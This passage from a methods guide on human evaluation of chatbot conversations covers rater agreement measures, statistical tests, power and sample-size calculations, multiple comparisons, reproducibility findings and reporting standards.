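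The team can also tell raters not to use AI and ask them afterwards whether they did, with payment guaranteed either way, but it shouldn't expect everyone who used AI to say so. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, 11 percent said they had ever used AI for a study. A method that hid individual answers gave an estimate of 14 percent, which was not significantly different. But among the 408 people whose chats the researchers examined, 68 percent appeared to have used AI for a study at least once. Some of that gap may come from classification errors. These people averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 submissions would flag many honest workers at least once. Other workers may have forgotten a single question they asked ChatGPT two years earlier. A question about the page they have just finished should be easier to answer.

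## Agreement between raters, statistics and sample size

After the raters finish, the team has 360 scores and has to work out how closely the raters agreed and whether any model's lead is larger than chance would produce. The team should choose the statistical test and the number of pages before rating begins, because analysis can't make up for a sample that is too small.

### Measuring agreement

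Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it counts a 4 and a 5 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 and a 5, and it can be high by chance. If two raters each tick "invented law" on a random 5 percent of transcripts without reading them, they will agree 90.5 percent of the time, almost always because both left the box empty.

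Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

For Likert ratings, Dₒ is usually the average squared difference between scores that different raters gave the same transcript. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, regardless of transcript. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, around 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that. It can be calculated when ratings are missing, so it suits a study in which each of 30 raters sees only four of the 40 scenarios.

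The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between transcripts rather than from raters or noise. One version leaves out differences in how strict raters are, and another counts them as disagreement.

In this example, three raters score the same five transcripts, and the lower rows compare Raters 2 and 3 with Rater 1.

| Transcript | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
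|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Percent agreement | | 0% | 80% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| ICC, ignoring strictness | | 1.00 | −0.23 |
| ICC, counting strictness | | 0.72 | −0.23 |

Rater 2 is always one point below Rater 1, so Dₒ is 1. Their ten scores have an average squared difference of 2.87, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.87, or 0.65. Rater 3 matches Rater 1 four times but is four points lower on T. That makes Dₒ 16/5, or 3.2, which is more than the 2.67 expected by chance.

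Rater 3 looks reliable and Rater 2 useless by percent agreement, but the other measures give the opposite result. Rater 2's strictness hardly affects a comparison of models on a shared page because it lowers every model's score equally. Rater 3's score for T could change which model wins, but it isn't necessarily wrong, because T may be a friendly letter with a false deadline that only Rater 3 noticed.

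Five transcripts are far too few to estimate agreement between raters reliably. Finch and colleagues had a second rater judge 100 of their 400 conversations to calculate alpha.

An ICC can also describe a single rater or the average of a group. If single raters have an ICC of 0.3, the average of three raters has an ICC of 0.56 and the average of 20 has an ICC of 0.90, though the individual raters agree no better. A paper should specify which of the two it reports.

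### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement between raters doesn't necessarily invalidate a comparison. In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) had crowd workers choose between single replies from ten chatbots, usually with three workers per choice. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was between 0.1 and 0.5. The researchers call this "seemingly unacceptably low", but they could still rank the chatbots with statistical significance.

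Ratings can show which model is preferred even when raters agree no more often than chance, because errors average out over many ratings. Suppose every rater has a 60 percent chance of preferring model A's conversation to model B's in every comparison. Two raters will agree 52 percent of the time, and kappa will be 0, because that is the agreement expected by chance when each rater picks A 60 percent of the time. Yet about 200 independent choices would be enough to detect A's lead four times out of five.

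The team needs to know why raters disagree, because different causes need different remedies. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that agreement scores can mix real differences of opinion with problems such as unclear instructions. Careless raters also lower agreement.

Careless judgments usually come from a few raters. Lee and colleagues were surprised when workers slightly preferred a basic chatbot to Blender, one of the two best. They read the judgments and found 54 in which the worker had chosen a clearly worse reply. Seven workers had made all 54, and on average they agreed with others less than chance would predict. The researchers checked only because the result was odd, so they would not have noticed careless choices that favoured Blender.

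Sedoc and Ungar (2020), in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, removed every worker whose judgments did not correlate significantly with those of the others, which excluded about 7 percent of the judgments. This rule doesn't depend on which model won, but it needs many judgments from each rater. In the three-model study, each rater gives only 12 scores, so even a rater whose true correlation with the others is 0.5 would often be removed. Known-answer questions are a better check in that study.

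When a question is vague, disagreement spreads across most of the raters, and some contradict themselves when they see the same page again because they are guessing what the question means. When raters disagree because of taste, they tend to repeat their own verdicts and fall into groups, such as tenants who like a blunt letter and those who like a tactful one.

Repeated pages can't always separate these two causes. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "pleasant" may do so every time, and their ratings will then look like those of someone with a stable preference. The team can ask a few raters for their reasons, then define the word more clearly and try again. If the disagreement disappears, the wording probably caused it, unless the new definition tells raters which style to prefer.

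Raters also agree less when the responses they compare differ little. In Sedoc and Ungar's data, kappa ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, depending on how vague the prompt was and how similar the chatbots were. If two chatbots write nearly the same letter, even careful raters will split almost evenly between them.

### Analysing side-by-side choices

When raters choose between two models, the simplest analysis is a binomial test, which calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as uneven. If model A wins 72 of 120 independent choices against model B, this probability (the p-value) is about 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

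But three raters who read the same scenario don't make independent choices. If A wrote an unusually good letter for that scenario, all three will probably prefer it. With a correlation of 0.3 between their choices, the 120 choices provide only about as much information as 75 independent ones. Sixty percent of 75 is 45 wins, and the p-value rises to about 0.1. The team can avoid this mistake by calculating A's share of the choices in each scenario and testing the 40 shares.

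A study also needs a rule for counting ties. If A wins 50 pages, loses 30 and ties 40, it wins 62.5 percent of the pages that weren't tied but 42 percent of all pages. Lee and colleagues calculated win rates both ways.

With several models, the Bradley–Terry model combines all the pairings into one score for each model, written θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Suppose language model A beats B 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C equally often. The statistical model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent of the time. If raters actually choose A and C equally often, one score per language model isn't enough to describe their preferences. The team can also add a term for position to the difference in scores, so that the statistical model estimates the advantage of appearing on the left instead of treating it as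 noise.

The ranking method can greatly change the results. On one set of 200 prompts, Blender came first when Lee and colleagues ranked chatbots by how many rivals each had beaten, but fourth under the TrueSkill rating system and fifth under Bradley–Terry. Counting beaten rivals gives a narrow win the same credit as a large one, which probably explains much of the difference. A team that chose its ranking method after seeing these results could therefore have influenced which chatbot won.

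### Analysing Likert ratings

When conversations from all the models appear on one page, the team can subtract one model's score from another's. This removes the effect of the rater's strictness and most of the effect of the scenario's difficulty. The team averages the three raters' differences for each scenario and runs a paired t-test on the 40 averages. The test compares the mean difference with its standard error, the typical size of the error in that mean.

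An ordinal mixed model uses the individual scores. It assumes that raters have a continuous impression of each transcript and that a set of cut-offs turns this into a score from 1 to 5:

log[P(score > k) / P(score ≤ k)] = model + position + rater + scenario − cₖ

Here cₖ is the cut-off between score k and the next one up. The rater term is how generous the rater is, and the scenario term is how easy the task was. Both are "random effects", meaning that the model treats the raters and scenarios as samples from larger groups, which makes it a mixed model.

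Some raters like language model B's style more than others do, and some scenarios suit B better, so the statistical model also needs terms for how each language model's advantage varies between raters and between scenarios. Without them, it will underestimate the uncertainty in B's lead. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) includes both kinds of variation in its simulations of rating studies.

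However, such a model may need more data than the study has. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) cites work by Moineddin, Matheson and Glazier showing that, for yes-or-no answers, even a very simple mixed-model design needed at least 50 groups with 50 observations each for reliable estimates. The three-model study has 40 scenarios with nine scores each, so it would be sensible to make the paired test the main analysis and use the ordinal model as a check.

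### Whether to average the scores

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to average Likert ratings, because the steps between points on the scale may not be equal. On the team's scale, moving from 2 to 3 removes an error that would harm the tenant, whereas moving from 4 to 5 saves the tenant a small edit.

Unequal steps between scores can change the winner. Suppose A gets a 3 on all ten pages, while B gets a 4 on six and a 2 on four. B wins by 3.2 to 3.0. Now suppose the five scores are worth 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7 to a tenant, because a harmful letter is much worse than an unfinished one. A then wins by 5.0 to 4.0.

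People who defend averages argue that a difference of 0.3 points is easy to understand, and that a t-test works well enough on dozens of pages even though the scores aren't normally distributed. The simple ordinal model also makes a questionable assumption, that a language model's advantage is the same at every cut-off on the rating scale. In many studies the two analyses will give the same answer.

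The team can check whether the argument matters for its own data by comparing, at each point on the scale, the share of A's scores at or above that point with B's share. If A's share is at least as high at every point, and higher at one or more, A has the higher average whatever the size of the steps between points. In the example, B has more scores of 4 or above but A has more of 3 or above, so which has the higher average depends on the size of the steps. Readers can make this check themselves if the team publishes the full distribution of scores.

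### How many pages the study needs

Power is the chance that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. Card and colleagues give the example of two chatbots, where 65 percent of people prefer one of them. A sample of 100 people gives a significant result more than 80 percent of the time, but a sample of 25 does so only about 30 percent of the time. Significant results from small samples also exaggerate the difference. With 25 people, a two-sided test is significant only if at least 18 prefer the same chatbot, so any significant result in the right direction shows a preference of 72 percent or more, when the true figure is 65 percent.

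The three-model study needs a similar calculation for Likert ratings. Let the standard deviation of the scores (their typical distance from the mean) be σ, and let r be the correlation between two models' scores on the same page. The correlation is positive because a hard scenario or a strict rater lowers both scores. The variance of the difference between the two scores is

2σ²(1 − r)

With σ = 1 and r = 0.5, this is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1. To detect a difference d with 80 percent power at the 5 percent threshold, the number of independent pages is

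n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ²(1 − r) / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. If the smallest difference worth finding is 0.3 points, n = 7.84 × 1 / 0.09, or about 87 pages.

If different raters scored each model separately, r would be 0, and the team would need about 174 ratings per model. That makes 522 ratings for three models, compared with 261 scores on 87 shared pages.

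The standard deviation and the correlation are guesses until the team has run a pilot. Finch and colleagues also assumed a standard deviation of 1, but noted that Smith and colleagues had found values between 0.8 and 1.3. The team would need 56 pages at 0.8 and 147 at 1.3. If the standard deviation were 1 but the correlation on a page were only 0.2, it would need 139 pages instead of 87. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of plausible values instead of relying on one.

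With 120 pages, the team seems to have more than enough. But the pages aren't independent, because three raters share each scenario. If their differences between A and B have a correlation of 0.3, the team has to divide the number of pages by

1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6

The 120 pages therefore give an effective sample size of 75, which is too small. The study has about a 74 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3, and the smallest difference it can detect with 80 percent power is 0.32. If A led by 0.3, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.53, so the team would know that A was ahead but not whether the lead was large enough to matter.

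Each rater also completes four pages, and someone who likes B's style will probably like it on all of them. If differences from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the divisor rises to 1.9 and the pages provide only as much information as 63 independent pages.

Finch and colleagues calculated that 100 conversations per chatbot would give 80 percent power to detect a standardised difference of 0.40. A standardised difference is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They assumed a standard deviation of 1, so the gap is 0.40 points. The three-model study can detect a smaller gap with fewer effective ratings because its raters score the models on the same page, whereas Finch and colleagues' raters scored each conversation separately.

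Many published studies are smaller than they should be. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons on Likert scales from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, and 69 percent used 100 items or fewer. They simulated the most common design, which had three workers and 100 items. With the variation they found in most of their data, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale's range, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

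### Why more scenarios help more than more raters

The table compares how much information different designs provide, using the same correlation of 0.3 between raters who share a scenario and leaving out the smaller effect of one person rating several pages.

| Scenarios | Raters per scenario | Pages to rate | Equivalent independent pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 75 |
| 40 | 6 | 240 | 96 |
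| 80 | 3 | 240 | 150 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 120 |

Doubling the raters adds the equivalent of 21 independent pages, while doubling the scenarios adds 75 for the same amount of reading. Even with thousands of raters, 40 scenarios give at most 40/0.3, or about 133, independent pages. The raters would establish very precisely which model did better in those 40 conversations, but the team wants to know which does better for tenants in general.

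To get the equivalent of 87 independent pages, the team needs 47 scenarios with three raters each, or 141 pages. Keeping the original 40 scenarios would take five raters each, or 200 pages. A simulated user makes extra transcripts easy to produce, but someone still has to write the fact sheets. Using one rater per scenario would be most efficient, but the team couldn't then measure agreement. It could instead assign three raters to a random quarter of the scenarios and one to each of the rest.

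Card and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice, recommending larger samples and "particularly" more workers per item. But their comparison doesn't hold the total number of ratings constant, since going from three workers to ten on the same items more than triples it. They were also addressing a different problem, which was that many studies had too few workers in total. In the papers they examined, three was the most common number of ratings per item and also the most common total number of workers, so in many studies the same three people probably rated everything.

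If only three people rated A, B and C, and the differences between A, B and C varied from person to person as assumed above, the standard error of A's lead could not fall below 0.18, however many scenarios they read. Detecting 0.3 points with 80 percent power requires a standard error of about 0.11. The team therefore needs many different raters overall, and its 30 are enough, but it doesn't need many of them on each scenario.

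Some scenarios are also more informative than others. Sedoc and Ungar used item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of each question together. In simplified form, the chance that the better chatbot gets a high score on a prompt is

1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − b))

Here θ is how much better the chatbot is than its rival, b is how large that advantage has to be before it shows on a given prompt, and α (unrelated to Krippendorff's α) is how sharply the prompt separates good chatbots from bad ones. In the study, the best prompts for comparing strong chatbots differed from the best ones for weak chatbots, and using only a well-chosen subset of prompts lost little statistical power.

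A scenario in which A, B and C all write a perfect letter takes 13 minutes of reading and gives almost no information about how they rank. The team can remove such scenarios after a pilot with other models, but removing them after seeing the scores of A, B and C would make the remaining gaps look larger than they are.

### Several comparisons, and choices made after seeing the data

Comparing three models in pairs takes three tests. If all three models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false difference about 12 percent of the time. Comparing the models on two behaviour labels as well brings the number of tests to nine.

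The Bonferroni correction, the simplest option, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05/3, the team needs about 116 independent pages instead of 87, which means 62 scenarios with three raters each. If the team mainly wants to know whether A beats B, it can name that comparison in advance, test it at 5 percent, and describe everything else as exploratory.

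Choices made during the analysis can produce false positives just as extra tests do, but readers can't see these choices. Suppose A leads B with a p-value of 0.08. The team then drops the pages with a "faulty user", drops the two fastest raters, or switches from averages to the share of 5s. Each decision is defensible, and one of them may well push the p-value below 0.05. Stopping early has the same effect: a team that tests after 40, 80 and 120 pages and stops at the first significant result will find a false difference about 11 percent of the time instead of 5.

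Researchers should write down their plan and register it publicly before collecting any ratings. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 questions to settle in advance, including how the researchers will select outputs, what raters will see and how much statistical power the sample has. The team can still run other analyses later, as long as it labels them as unplanned.

### Reusing the same transcripts

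Smith and colleagues point out that stored transcripts let different papers compare new models with the same earlier conversations. But rating old transcripts again is not an independent repeat of the study. If B did unusually well by chance in several of the 40 conversations, that advantage will remain when 30 new raters read them. In the worked example, the choice of conversations alone contributes an error margin of about ±0.17 points to the difference between A and B, and adding new raters cannot reduce it.

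Near-duplicate prompts cause a milder form of the same problem. Two of the prompts in Sedoc and Ungar's study asked whether the chatbot was a leader or a follower, and differed only in which word came first. They grouped prompts whose results had a correlation above 0.6 and averaged the scores within each group, so that similar questions wouldn't count as separate evidence. Scores from ten scenarios about withheld deposits may need to be grouped and averaged in the same way.

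The team should also test the models on different transcripts from the ones it used to develop the study. If it rewrote the rating question until the results on those 40 scenarios looked sensible, or adjusted model B after reading its failures on them, it needs new scenarios for the final comparison.

### How often human evaluations repeat

The best evidence on whether human evaluations give the same results when repeated comes from ReproNLP, a project in which laboratories repeat published evaluations as closely as they can. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) covers the latest and probably last round, which had eight repeats of six studies. Five of the eight ranked every pair of systems in the same order as the original study.

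In the other three, the original and repeat results disagreed badly. In one study, six people rated how well systems preserved a sentence's meaning. The system that originally came first, with 90 out of 100, came last in the repeat with 46. In another, two people checked three systems' scientific definitions for mistakes. Both found errors in 16, 33 and 67 percent of the definitions, respectively. When two new people repeated the check, those figures were 57, 51 and 54 percent, which nearly erased the differences between the systems.

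When a rating study is repeated, the scores can change a lot even if the ranking stays the same. Three sets of questions and answers about children's stories scored 4.71, 4.08 and 4.95 out of 5 for readability in the original study, and 3.85, 3.14 and 4.38 in the repeat. A team therefore shouldn't compare its new model's average score with one from someone else's paper.

Belz and colleagues measure how much scores vary between repeats of an evaluation as a percentage of the mean, with a correction for small samples. They call variation up to about 10 percent good, between that and about 30 percent medium, and anything higher poor. By those limits, variation was good in 8 of the 26 evaluations ReproNLP covered from 2023 to 2025, medium in 13 and poor in 5.

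Evaluations with more raters tended to be more reproducible, as did those with fewer possible answers. Of the nine evaluations with variation below 11 percent, seven offered at most three answers. Relative judgments varied by 16 percent on average, compared with 23 percent for direct ratings. These are only associations, and in studies with many raters and a simple choice, the question may also have been easier.

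The typical paper would probably do worse, because the original researchers had agreed to take part and supplied detailed information that most papers leave out. The project also mainly covered summaries, paraphrases and other short texts, which are easier to judge than sixteen-turn conversations. The repeats had new raters judge the systems' existing outputs, so they don't show whether new conversations would have given the same result.

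When a repeat of a human evaluation disagreed with the original, Belz and colleagues also asked language models to do the rating. For the scientific definitions, the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original study. This makes the original result somewhat more believable, although language models may share a bias with the original raters. The researchers also warn that the repeat study may have recruited unusual raters.

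### What to report

Most papers don't contain enough information for others to try to repeat the study. Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers on longer generated texts from 2024 and 2025 against 20 items that researchers should report. The median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20. Only 46 percent gave an agreement score, 9 percent reported statistical measures such as confidence, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The check was lenient, since any mention of an item counted.

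*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) is the latest version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form that makes it harder to omit details of a study. Researchers should ideally complete it before the study and publish it with the results. It covers the systems, the raters and their training, what raters saw, the power calculation, the statistical tests, and agreement between raters and within the same rater. It has no specific questions about the order of candidates on a page or the settings of a simulated user, so researchers studying conversations have to add them.

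For the three-model study, a full record would include the following.

| Part of the study | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Conversations | All scenarios, fact sheets and transcripts; the model versions and dates; the eight settings of the simulated user; the number of runs and how the team chose among them |
| Page | The exact instructions, questions and scale; a screenshot; the method of assigning orders |
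| Raters | Where and when the team recruited them; screening, training, pay and relevant background; how many pages each completed |
| Exclusions | The rules, the date the team wrote them, the number of people and pages removed, and the result without the exclusions |
| Scores | Every score with an anonymous rater number, the scenario, model, position, place in the session and time taken |
| Analysis | The registered plan and any departures from it; the power calculation; the treatment of ties, repeated raters and multiple comparisons; the code |
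| Results | Each difference with its confidence interval, the full distribution of scores, and agreement with the name of the measure |

The individual scores are the most valuable item, because other researchers can use them to redo the analysis and correct mistakes, which even careful papers contain. Mei and colleagues report 81 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.51 for the yes-or-no questions in their own study, but a sample paragraph they offer as a model for other researchers gives 73 percent and 0.54. They have published their code and annotations, so readers can start there to look for the cause of the discrepancy.
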